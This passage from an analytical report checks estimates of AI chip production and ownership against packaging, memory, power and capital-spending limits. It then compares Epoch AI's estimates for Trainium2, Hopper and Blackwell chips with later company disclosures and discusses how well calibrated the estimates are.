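The ranges so far all come from revenue, prices and product mix. Evidence that doesn't depend on those inputs can narrow them. For example, TSMC can package only a limited number of chips in a year, which sets an upper limit, and data centres that are running must contain chips, which sets a lower one. These limits can't determine the number of chips, but they can rule out values at either end of a range. They help most when they are well known and close to the estimate.

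### How many chips TSMC could package

Nearly all advanced AI chips designed outside China go through a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which mounts the dies and memory on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC does this on wafers, so the number of wafers it can process limits the number of chips. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity. Epoch AI relies on analysts' reports of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a month at the end of 2025. If capacity grew steadily in between, TSMC could process 600,000 to 690,000 wafers in 2025.

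The number of chips per wafer depends on the size of the interposer. A Blackwell chip has two processor dies, each close to the largest size a chip factory can print (26 by 33 millimetres). It also has eight stacks of memory, each about 11 millimetres square, with four on either side of the dies. The interposer therefore measures at least 52 by 55 millimetres. A wafer is 300 millimetres across, and the outer 3 millimetres are unusable. The usable area has room for a grid of four columns and five rows without the four corner positions, or 16 chips.

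Some packages fail. Epoch AI puts the yield at 95 to 99% for the older version of CoWoS and somewhat lower for the version that Blackwell uses. Assuming 90%,

maximum number of chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield = 645,000 × 16 × 0.9 ≈ 9.3 million.

At 2.5 H100-equivalents per Blackwell, that is about 23 million H100-equivalents, roughly twice what Epoch AI estimates designers sold in 2025. This limit is too high to be of much use, but three corrections lower it. First, chips leave the packaging line about eight weeks after they enter it, so the chips sold in 2025 used the capacity of November 2024 to October 2025, which was smaller. Second, other companies took part of that capacity. JP Morgan estimates 96,000 wafers for Broadcom and 52,000 for AMD in 2025. Third, Nvidia also packaged older chips. It sold about 1.1 million of them between January and October, and had about 1.3 million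 more that it couldn't sell or hadn't yet sold. These were H20s that it couldn't sell because of export rules imposed in April, and about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year. The older chips have smaller packages than Blackwell, and about 29 fit on a wafer.

| | Wafers |
|---|---|
| Capacity, November 2024 to October 2025 | 580,000 |
| Broadcom and AMD | −148,000 |
| Nvidia's older chips | −87,000 |
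| Left for Blackwell, Amazon and smaller designers | 345,000 |

The remaining wafers could yield about 5 million working Blackwells. The chip count in the section on server sales is about 3 million for 2025, so the upper limit is still two-thirds above the estimate. Subtracting Amazon's chips would lower the limit further, but each subtraction makes it depend more on sales data. The estimate of Nvidia's older chips, for example, comes partly from Nvidia's revenue.

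Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia, 377,000 wafers in 2025, can't serve as a limit because Epoch AI calculated it from its estimates of chip sales. It is useful for comparison with estimates from analysts who start from the factories. For 2024, Epoch AI has 187,000 wafers for Nvidia and JP Morgan has 192,000. They agree less on Google, where Epoch AI has 51,000 wafers for TPUs in 2024 and JP Morgan has 70,000 for Broadcom. Either Epoch AI's TPU count is too low or JP Morgan's number includes chips that Broadcom made for Meta. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so outsiders can't tell which.

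### Which supply limit is closest

Memory and leading-edge wafers limit chip output in the same way. The larger the share of a component's supply that designers are estimated to have used, the less room there is for the chip count to be too low. If the four largest US designers are estimated to have used 87% of packaging capacity, their true output can be at most 15% above the estimate (1 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 1.15), provided the capacity estimate is right.

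| Component, 2025 | Share used by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD | Most that true output could exceed the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 87% | 15% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 90% | 11% |
| Leading-edge wafers | 10% | Tenfold |

These shares come from Epoch AI's methodology. Another Epoch AI page lists shares of over 90% for both packaging and memory and about 12% for wafers. That packaging share would reduce the room for error in packaging from 15% to under 11%.

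The tightest limit changes from quarter to quarter. Packaging was the tightest in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used 98 to 99% of it. TSMC then added packaging capacity, and the designers' share fell to about 85%. Their share of memory rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Wafers hardly limited AI chip production in 2025, because phone and computer makers used most of them and AI companies could outbid those buyers. That may have changed, because Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) already lists 3-nanometre wafers among the shortages, along with memory and data centres.

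Quarterly limits are weaker than annual ones because a factory delay of a few weeks moves chips from one quarter to the next. For the whole of 2025, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* puts the probability that its estimated demand exceeded supply at about zero for packaging and about 5% for memory. But for the first quarter alone, a meaningful share of its simulated results exceeded the packaging limit.

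Even these limits would not have revealed a real error in Epoch AI's model, which counts 460,000 fewer Blackwells up to October 2025 than Nvidia says it shipped. Making the missing chips would have taken about 5% each of the year's packaging capacity and memory, and that much of both was spare.

Another weakness of the memory limit is that the public figure for supply is in dollars. Micron, one of the three makers, put the market at about $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion. Converting dollars into chips requires a price per gigabyte, and Epoch AI's sources range from $10 to $20. If all $35 billion had gone into GB300s, with 288 gigabytes each and a tenth of the packages failing, the maximum would be 5.5 million chips at $20 per gigabyte and 10.9 million at $10. Prices also change over time, and TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts that the average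 will dip in 2026 and surge in 2027. TrendForce tracks each maker's output directly, which would avoid the conversion, but only subscribers can see the numbers.

Nvidia doesn't separate H100 from H200 sales, so a million Hopper chips could have used anywhere from 80 to 141 million gigabytes of memory. To estimate memory shipments, Epoch AI models the switch from the H100 to the H200 with a curve through six public data points.

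An upper limit based on one year's memory imports can be too low if companies stockpiled memory earlier. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million memory stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before US export rules closed the market. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks and its 910C uses eight. SemiAnalysis's 2025 projection for Huawei, the highest in the section on revenue, would therefore need about 5.8 million stacks, fewer than Samsung shipped in that one month. Someone who compared the projection only with China's 2025 memory imports might wrongly reject it. But the shipment estimate and the projection both come from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is weak evidence that the projection is right.

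### What buyers could have spent

A company can't spend more on equipment than its total capital expenditure, which listed companies publish. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the year to January 2026 was about $190 billion, and Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 was $72 billion, so Meta can't have accounted for more than 38% of Nvidia's sales. Analysts estimated Meta's share at about 11% in 2024, so this limit is too loose to be useful on its own.

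Epoch AI also looks at how these figures change over time. It assumes that a company's share of Nvidia's sales stays constant, estimates the company's spending with Nvidia in each period, and divides that by its capital expenditure. The resulting fraction should rise when a company shifts its budget towards AI. It reached about 30% for both Microsoft and Meta in 2024.

If Microsoft's share stayed at 21% in 2025, it would have bought roughly $40 billion of Nvidia hardware, or 36% of its $110 billion capital expenditure, which is plausible. If Meta's share stayed at 11%, it would have bought roughly $21 billion, or 29% of its capital expenditure. That would be a slightly smaller fraction than the year before, even though Meta's spending soared, presumably because of AI. Epoch AI thinks the fraction should have risen instead, so it raises Meta's share to about 13%, which brings the fraction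 to 34%.

This is a fairly rough test of plausibility. Epoch AI also estimated more directly, from each company's capital expenditure, how much it could have spent on Nvidia hardware. That gave about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Epoch AI considers both results consistent with the analysts' figures, so the evidence can't distinguish 11% from 13% for Meta, a difference of about 75,000 Blackwell chips. The test is even weaker for Google and Amazon, which also spend heavily on their own chips and, in Amazon's case, on warehouses. It also misses any chips that a company rents instead of buying.

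### Sites and statements as lower limits

Satellite images show when a data centre's buildings and cooling equipment are finished, and permits often state how much power it will have. Analysts convert that power into a number of chips. Adding up an owner's sites gives a lower limit, since the owner must have at least the chips running there. Epoch AI bases its estimate for xAI on the company's two large sites near Memphis, Tennessee. The estimate is probably a little low, because chips arrive some time before they start running. It also leaves out a smaller site in Atlanta that reportedly holds about 12,000 GPUs.

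A site may hold fewer chips than estimated, so its lower limit should come from the low end of the estimate's range. Epoch AI gives its data-centre estimates an 80% interval of about a factor of 1.5 either way, which becomes a factor of 1.7 for a 90% interval. It estimates that one of Amazon's sites has 320,000 chips, so the 90% interval gives a lower limit of 190,000. Company statements can narrow the range for a particular site.

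An estimate has to settle who owns a site's computing equipment before counting it towards anyone's total. At the Abilene data centre in Texas, Oracle reportedly buys the computing equipment, OpenAI uses it, and other companies own the buildings. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) assigns each GPU to its owner or operator and does not count it again for the tenant. It also separates deployed GPUs from those that companies are installing or have only announced, and only the deployed ones belong in a lower limit.

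Counts reported by owners are more reliable than images, especially in regulatory filings, where a false statement has legal consequences. Plans are much weaker evidence, so Meta's unconfirmed target for 2024 cannot serve as a lower limit.

### Checking a company against its power supply

A data centre's power capacity gives both an upper and a lower limit on its chip count. The data centre can't run more chips than it has power for, and its owner has a strong reason not to leave expensive capacity unused. The upper limit is firmer, because new buildings stand partly empty for a while.

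CoreWeave shows how the check works, because its filings give both numbers. It ended 2023 with 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity, and 2024 with 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts. During 2024 it therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts:

290 megawatts ÷ 197,000 GPUs ≈ 1,470 watts per GPU.

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and the rest of the power used per GPU goes to the server's other parts, storage and networking. Epoch AI checked the estimated total against the specifications of an H100 server, which allow 1,275 watts per GPU. It added 14% for equipment outside the server and got 1,454 watts, about 1% below the estimate.

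This close match supports two assumptions. The first is that the new chips were nearly all H100s and H200s. Blackwell chips need about 2,080 watts each on the same basis, so 290 megawatts would have run only 139,000 of them. The second is that CoreWeave's megawatts cover computing equipment but not cooling, since including cooling would have pushed the figure well above 1,454 watts.

In 2025 CoreWeave published its power capacity each quarter, but not its number of GPUs. Capacity rose by 490 megawatts over the year, to 850 megawatts. The number of chips this power could run depends on the type of chip.

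| If all the new chips were | Watts per GPU | GPUs on 490 megawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,472 | 333,000 | 333,000 |
| GB200 | 2,080 | 236,000 | 589,000 |
| GB300 | 2,258 | 217,000 | 543,000 |

Adding the 250,000 older GPUs gives a total of about 580,000 to 840,000 H100-equivalents. This range assumes that the new capacity was full, but it doesn't require knowing what CoreWeave bought. Epoch AI narrows the range by assuming a mix of chips and a delay between purchase and use. It sets the delay at one quarter in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year, reasoning that nobody would leave billions of dollars of GPUs in storage for three months. This gives 247,000 new GPUs and the fleet of 781,000 H100-equivalents mentioned earlier.

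Epoch AI's revenue check on that fleet assumes rents of $2 an hour for an H100 and $3 for a Blackwell. At the assumed 80% use, the older GPUs alone would bring in

249,000 GPUs × $2 × 8,760 hours × 80% ≈ $3.5 billion.

That is about 70% of the predicted $4.93 billion, and it comes from GPUs whose number CoreWeave had already published. More than half of the new capacity arrived in the last quarter and earned rent for only half of that quarter on average, so these late additions contribute about 6% of the prediction. If Epoch AI's estimate of them were off by half, its predicted revenue would change by 3%. A ten-cent error in the hourly price of an H100 would have a slightly larger effect. The revenue test therefore confirms the estimated size of the fleet at the start of 2025 far better than at the end of the year.

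Checking chip counts against power can also catch errors. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 CoreWeave had bought 79,000 GPUs that were still waiting for power and would use about 70 megawatts. That would be under 900 watts each, less than the rating of a single Blackwell chip even without the rest of the server. If 79,000 is a number of H100-equivalents, it means about 32,000 Blackwells at 2,200 watts each, which matches the 70 megawatts. Epoch AI's total of 520,000 GPUs is also consistent only with that reading.

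For the whole world, power is a much looser limit. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that the world's electricity, about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, could run billions of AI chips. It then assumes that AI gets 1% of that electricity, which would cap computing power at about 10²³ operations per second, or roughly 50 million H100s if cooling is ignored. But the 1% is an assumption about demand, not a physical limit. Data centres of all kinds already used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the IEA, and producers can build more power stations.

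### Limits from totals alone

Suppose that 60 of every 100 chips are the newest type and 75 of every 100 are in the United States, but nobody has published how many are both. If the newest chips went to the United States first, all 60 could be there. At the other extreme, the 25 chips outside the United States could all be the newest type, which leaves 35 of them inside. The true number lies between 35 and 60. In general, if A and B are the two groups in a total of N,

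the larger of 0 and (A + B − N) ≤ chips in both groups ≤ the smaller of A and B.

Maurice Fréchet set out these limits for probabilities in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935). Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis applied them to population statistics in *An Alternative to Ecological Correlation* (1953) and pointed out that totals for smaller areas give narrower limits. Dividing chips by period also narrows the limits. Suppose that 30 of the 100 chips date from before the newest type existed, and that 18 of those are in the United States. The other 70 then include all 60 of the newest chips and 57 chips in the United States, so between 47 and 57 of the newest chips are in the United States.

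These limits are as reliable as the totals behind them, because they require no assumptions about who bought which chips. But both totals must cover the same chips in the same unit. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (April 2026) forecast that Blackwell's share of Nvidia's high-end shipments would rise from 61% to 71%. That share can't be combined in the formula with the 72% of AI computing power that the United States has received since 2022, because the first is a share of Nvidia's chips in one year and the second is a share of all designers' computing power over several years.

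A better match is the estimate that Blackwell made up half of all the peak computing power sold by mid-2026. With 50% for Blackwell and 72% for the United States, Blackwells in the United States account for between 22% and 50% of the world's AI computing power. China has about 10% of the total, and US rules bar the sale of Blackwells there. If China has none, all Blackwells are within the other 90%, which raises the lower limit to 50 + 72 − 90 = 32%. At least 64% of all Blackwell computing power would then be in the United States. Smuggled Blackwells would lower the 32% by perhaps a percentage point or two.

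### Using the limits together

An estimator can apply all of these limits in four steps:

1. Collect every limit that bears on the quantity, convert them to one unit and one period, and give each its own error range.
2. Discard estimates that fall outside the limits.
3. If the remaining estimates don't fit together, adjust the inputs with the weakest evidence and leave the well-supported ones alone.
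4. Report the range that is left, and name the evidence that sets each end.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the second step is to sample the limit at random from its range, then discard each draw that breaks it. Moving those draws to the limit instead would pile up results there. If a limit eliminates most of the draws, an input or the limit is probably wrong, and the estimator should find out which before continuing.

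Oracle's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 is a good test case because few analysts have estimated it. That revenue was about $165 billion from November 2024 to October 2025.

| Evidence | Limit on Oracle's share |
|---|---|
| Oracle's entire capital expenditure, $35 billion | At most 21% |
| Nvidia's figure of about 50% for four large cloud companies, less 39% for Microsoft, Amazon and Google | At most about 11% |
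| Roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene by September 2025 | At least 4%, or 2% at the low end of the site estimate |

The 21% is the most reliable of the three figures, but it is too high because Oracle also pays for many things that Nvidia doesn't sell. The 11% is what remains after subtracting the other three companies' shares, so it should be a point higher for every point those shares are overestimated.

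The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for Abilene. If Oracle spent all of this in that year, it would account for 24% of Nvidia's revenue and exceed Oracle's total capital expenditure, so the estimator discards the figure. Epoch AI adds that 400,000 of these chips should cost about $20 billion, and suggests the $40 billion may include other equipment or a later expansion.

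Analysts' estimates for 2024 are 21% for Microsoft, 8% each for Amazon and Google and about 5% for Oracle. They total 42%, still short of the roughly 50% that Nvidia reported for the four companies for most of 2025. Epoch AI kept Microsoft at 21% because its capital expenditure supported that figure. The evidence for the other three was thinner, so Epoch AI raised Amazon and Google to about 9% each and Oracle to between 7 and 8%. The new total is 46 or 47%, as close to Nvidia's figure as the other evidence allowed. Oracle's share could still range from about 2%, based on Abilene, to about 11%, based on Nvidia's statement about its cloud customers.

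## How estimates compared with later disclosures

Supply limits and power checks can show that an estimate is wrong, but rarely by how much. Measuring the error requires a figure from a company that sold or bought the chips. Amazon and Nvidia have each disclosed one for chips that Epoch AI has estimated. Amazon's is the better test because Epoch AI published its estimate before Amazon disclosed the figure.

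### Amazon's Trainium2

Epoch AI published the first edition of its chip sales data on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At that time, Epoch AI estimated the number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million. Four weeks later, in its fourth-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported "1.4 million chips landed". The estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the computing power of an H100, so the 1.1 million excess chips were equivalent to about 730,000 H100s, or nearly 5% of the first published world total.

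Epoch AI had worked outwards from two data centres that Amazon runs for Anthropic as part of a programme called Project Rainier. It later set out this reasoning as a model:

total Trainium2s = chips at the two sites ÷ the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s.

| Input, end of 2025 | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at New Carlisle, Indiana | 714,000 | 500,000–1 million |
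| Chips at Madison, Mississippi | 320,000 | 190,000–540,000 |
| The sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s | Not given | 70–85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s | Not given | 60–90% |
| Total Trainium2s | 1.9 million | 1.3–2.7 million |

Amazon's figure is inside the final range, but Epoch AI wrote this version after Amazon disclosed the figure, so the match doesn't test the model's ability to predict it.

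The two shares were the most likely source of error. About 1.03 million chips at the sites would be 41% of all Trainium2s if the total was 2.5 million, or 74% if it was 1.4 million. The ranges in the table allow for 42% to 77%. There were signs that the true share was high. Amazon's rental revenue from Trainium2 jumped in the quarter when Rainier was coming online, and SemiAnalysis had reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user. Epoch AI cited both, but called its range for Anthropic's share a "rough guess".

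The site counts could also have been too high, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which input was wrong. In its February release, Amazon said Project Rainier had "500,000+" chips, and it often uses "Project Rainier" to mean New Carlisle alone. If New Carlisle had only 500,000 chips, the two sites would have held 820,000, and the same model would give about 1.5 million. But Amazon had already reported nearly 500,000 in October, so the February number may have been out of date.

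Other evidence pointed to the right answer. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. A SemiAnalysis chart showed 2025 production at about four times that of 2024, which implies another 275,000 or so from 2024 and a total just under 1.4 million. This evidence would have looked less convincing in January than it does in hindsight, because the forecast was almost a year old and chips leave the packaging line well before they reach a data centre. Still, averaging this total with the figure of 2.5 million would have halved the error.

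Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%* quotes Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, as saying "over 1.4 million", so the figure is a minimum, though presumably he would have said 1.5 million if he could. The date of the figure and the meaning of "landed" are also uncertain. If the figure is for early February, about 125,000 of the chips arrived after New Year, at the pace Epoch AI assumes for late 2025, and the end-of-year total was nearer 1.3 million. If "landed" covers only running chips, including those awaiting installation would raise the total.

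Leaving out the newer Trainium3 seems to have caused little error, because Amazon later said the chip began shipping only at the start of 2026.

### Amazon's later figures

Amazon announced with its first-quarter results that it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips in the past 12 months, over half of them Trainium. That means at least 1.05 million Trainium chips of all generations. Epoch AI's rough timeline has about 875,000 Trainium2 chips arriving between April and December 2025, so only about 175,000 more Trainium chips would be needed in early 2026 to reach that minimum. The estimate is easily consistent with Amazon's disclosure, though this is a weak test of its accuracy.

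The rest of the 2.1 million is harder to explain. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips outside China over those 12 months, and Epoch AI attributes about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Amazon, so Amazon would have bought about 400,000. That would leave 1.7 million Trainiums, more than 800,000 of them in a single quarter, whereas Epoch AI counts only 650,000 for the previous half-year. If Amazon counted each Blackwell die as a GPU, as Nvidia's chief executive does, its Nvidia purchases could total up to 800,000 "chips", and the Trainium figure would fall to a more believable 1.3 million. Alternatively, Amazon may have bought more from Nvidia than Epoch AI thinks.

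In October 2026 Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, according to 龙 on Wallstreetcn. That is about 2.25 million a year, only 7% more than the minimum for the year to spring. But Amazon expected its spending on capital equipment to rise from $132 billion in 2025 to about $220 billion in 2026. More expensive chips could explain part of the difference, as could the gap between chips arriving and Amazon installing them. The rate covers every brand of chip, so it can't be used to update the Trainium count.

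Amazon's revenue figures also changed scope. In February it reported an annual revenue rate of over $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton, its general-purpose processor. The next quarter it reported over $20 billion, but that figure also included its Nitro chips, so the increase doesn't show that Trainium sales doubled in three months.

### Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips

In late 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, for $100 billion, and 3 million Blackwells by October, excluding China in both cases. Epoch AI's revenue model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, 8% more than Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwells, 15% fewer. Its total number of chips is therefore only 2% below his. The gap in computing power is larger, at about 7%. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the model gives about 10.7 million H100-equivalents and Huang's figures give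 11.5 million.

Mistaking the 6 million dies on Huang's slide for chips would make it seem that the model had missed more than half of the Blackwells. Epoch AI's figures also include about 1.4 million H20s sold in China in 2024 and 2025, which should be excluded from the comparison.

Rounding could explain the Hopper gap, because 4.3 million rounds to 4 million, but not the Blackwell gap. If Huang rounded to the nearest million dies, the true number of Blackwell chips was between 2.75 million and 3.25 million, and the model's estimate is below that range. Epoch AI adds that the head of a listed company would be more likely to round down than up, which would make the shortfall larger.

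Epoch AI's estimate of Hopper revenue matches Huang's figures less closely than its estimate of the chip count does. Its split of Nvidia's compute revenue gives Hopper about $126 billion, compared with Huang's $100 billion. Huang's figures of $100 billion and 4 million chips imply an average price of $25,000. At that price, $126 billion would have bought 5 million chips, too many to round to 4 million. Epoch AI therefore thinks the average price was closer to $30,000, which would give 4.2 million chips. It suggests several causes for the $26 billion gap.

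| Possible cause | How much of the $26 billion it could explain |
|---|---|
| Huang rounded to one significant figure | All of it |
| Some Hopper revenue was really Blackwell revenue | Up to about $11 billion |
| Nvidia sold some chips inside complete servers | $6 billion to $8 billion |
| Some Hopper revenue came from the cheaper L40 | $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023 |
| Software and cloud rental earned more than assumed | About $1.3 billion per percentage point |

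Server parts may not explain the gap, since Huang's total arguably includes them too. Rounding probably accounts for much of it, because without rounding nearly every other cause would have to be at its maximum to produce a gap this large.

Moving revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would improve both counts, but not by enough to bring Blackwell to 3 million chips. Blackwell earned $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, and Nvidia's compute revenue over the next three quarters was $111.0 billion. In the first of those three quarters, other chips earned about $10.5 billion. If all the later compute revenue had come from Blackwell, it would have earned about $111 billion by October. At the model's average price of about $39,000, that is 2.8 million chips. Nvidia also said that Hopper sales rose in the quarter after April, so the real limit is lower.

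At least part of the Blackwell error must therefore come from the price. The model attributes roughly $100 billion to Blackwell, which works out to $33,000 per chip for 3 million chips. That is the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for the GB200 and below its range for the GB300. HSBC's estimate of the rack price supports a figure this low, but Apple reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU for GB300 racks. Apple isn't a large buyer of this hardware, though, and probably paid more than the hyperscalers. Sales of plain B200s or the weaker B100 would also lower the average price. If B100s explain the gap, the missing chips would add less computing power than the same number of B200s. Epoch AI has not resolved the difference.

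### Omdia's count of buyers

Nvidia has also disclosed its largest customers' share of revenue, which can be used to check Omdia's late-2024 count of the H100s and H200s each company bought that year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million of these chips in 2024.

| Buyer | Omdia's count | Share of 2.7 million | Epoch AI's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 18% | 21% |
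| Meta | 224,000 | 8% | 11% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7% | 8% |
| Google | 169,000 | 6% | 8% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 5% | About 5% |
| Total | 1.2 million | 44% | About 53% |

The last column relies partly on Omdia's figures, because Epoch AI averaged them with Bloomberg's after scaling them up, and had only Omdia's for Oracle. Nvidia's own statements are therefore a better check. Nvidia attributed roughly 45% of its data-centre revenue to cloud providers in the quarter to July 2024 and about 50% in the quarter to January 2025. Epoch AI takes "cloud providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Omdia's counts give those four only 36% of the chips, or 975,000. A share of 45 to 50% would be 1.2 million to 1.35 million chips.

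Some of the gap could come from Epoch AI's total, but if that total is 8% too high, like the model's Hopper count, the four companies' share rises only to 39%. Omdia also made its estimate before the year ended and may have missed late deliveries. Its number for Meta is a third below the 340,000 chips Meta planned to buy, which suggests an undercount if Meta carried out the plan. Omdia's counts therefore look at least a fifth too low, though the ranking of buyers seems sound. Epoch AI sensibly kept Omdia's proportions but scaled the total up to match Bloomberg's estimates, with an allowance for Oracle.

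### Errors that the estimators found

Most of Epoch AI's corrections came from its own checks or from outside experts, and only the one for Trainium2 followed a company's disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Correction | What prompted it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 | Researchers found a bug in the code | Almost none on the Hopper total |
| 29 January | TPU versions and Broadcom's margin | Advice from experts | 5% more chips, 36% more computing power |
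| 23 March | Trainium2 count | Amazon's statement | 44% fewer chips |
| 15 April | Oracle's Nvidia chips | Totals that didn't match | About 1 million fewer H100-equivalents |

The price bug weakens the Hopper comparison, because the researchers chose the corrected prices partly to stay close to Huang's total.

The Oracle error was in the chip ownership data. Epoch AI had listed Oracle's Nvidia chips under Oracle but had not properly subtracted them from the "Other" category, so it counted them twice. This inflated the world total by about 5%, slightly more than the Trainium2 error did, even though every individual estimate could have been correct. The ownership and sales data should have the same total, so comparing the two totals would have revealed the mistake.

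The TPU revision came three weeks after the first edition, without any disclosure. Epoch AI's estimate of spending rose by less than 3%, so users who checked only spending would have missed the large change in computing power.

### What so few cases show about calibration

An estimator is well calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. Testing this requires disclosed figures, and it matters whether the estimator already knew them when making the estimates.

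| Quantity | Estimate | Disclosure | Estimate ÷ disclosure | Disclosure known first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2, first edition | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 1.79 | No |
| Trainium2, data-centre model | 1.9 million | 1.4 million | 1.36 | Yes |
| Hopper chips to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 1.08 | Yes |
| Hopper revenue to October 2025 | $126 billion | $100 billion | 1.26 | Yes |
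| Blackwell chips to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 0.85 | Yes |
| Four cloud companies' share of Nvidia, 2024 (Omdia) | 36% of chips | 45–50% of revenue | 0.72–0.80 | In part |

Only the first row is a blind test, and it has the largest error, a factor of 1.8. That is outside the factor of about 1.5 that Epoch AI gives for most of its intervals. But Trainium was also the chip family whose estimates Epoch AI trusted least, so the large error is consistent with its own ranking. The site counts gave a valid lower limit, since the two data centres' 1.03 million chips were fewer than Amazon's total.

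One miss is weak evidence that the intervals are too narrow. Even perfectly calibrated 90% intervals have a 27% chance of at least one miss in three independent tests (1 − 0.9³). The Hopper and Blackwell counts aren't independent, because both are estimated from the same pool of revenue. It would take about 25 independent disclosures to distinguish intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time from intervals that contain it only 70% of the time. Six or more misses in those 25 would suggest that the intervals are too narrow.

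Disclosures are also an unrepresentative sample, because companies tend to publish numbers for products that are selling well. If an analyst overestimates sales of a chip that sells poorly, its maker has little reason to publish the correct number. Intel told investors in late 2024 to expect sales of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. It wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025, and Epoch AI found no Gaudi revenue figure after the forecast. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power.
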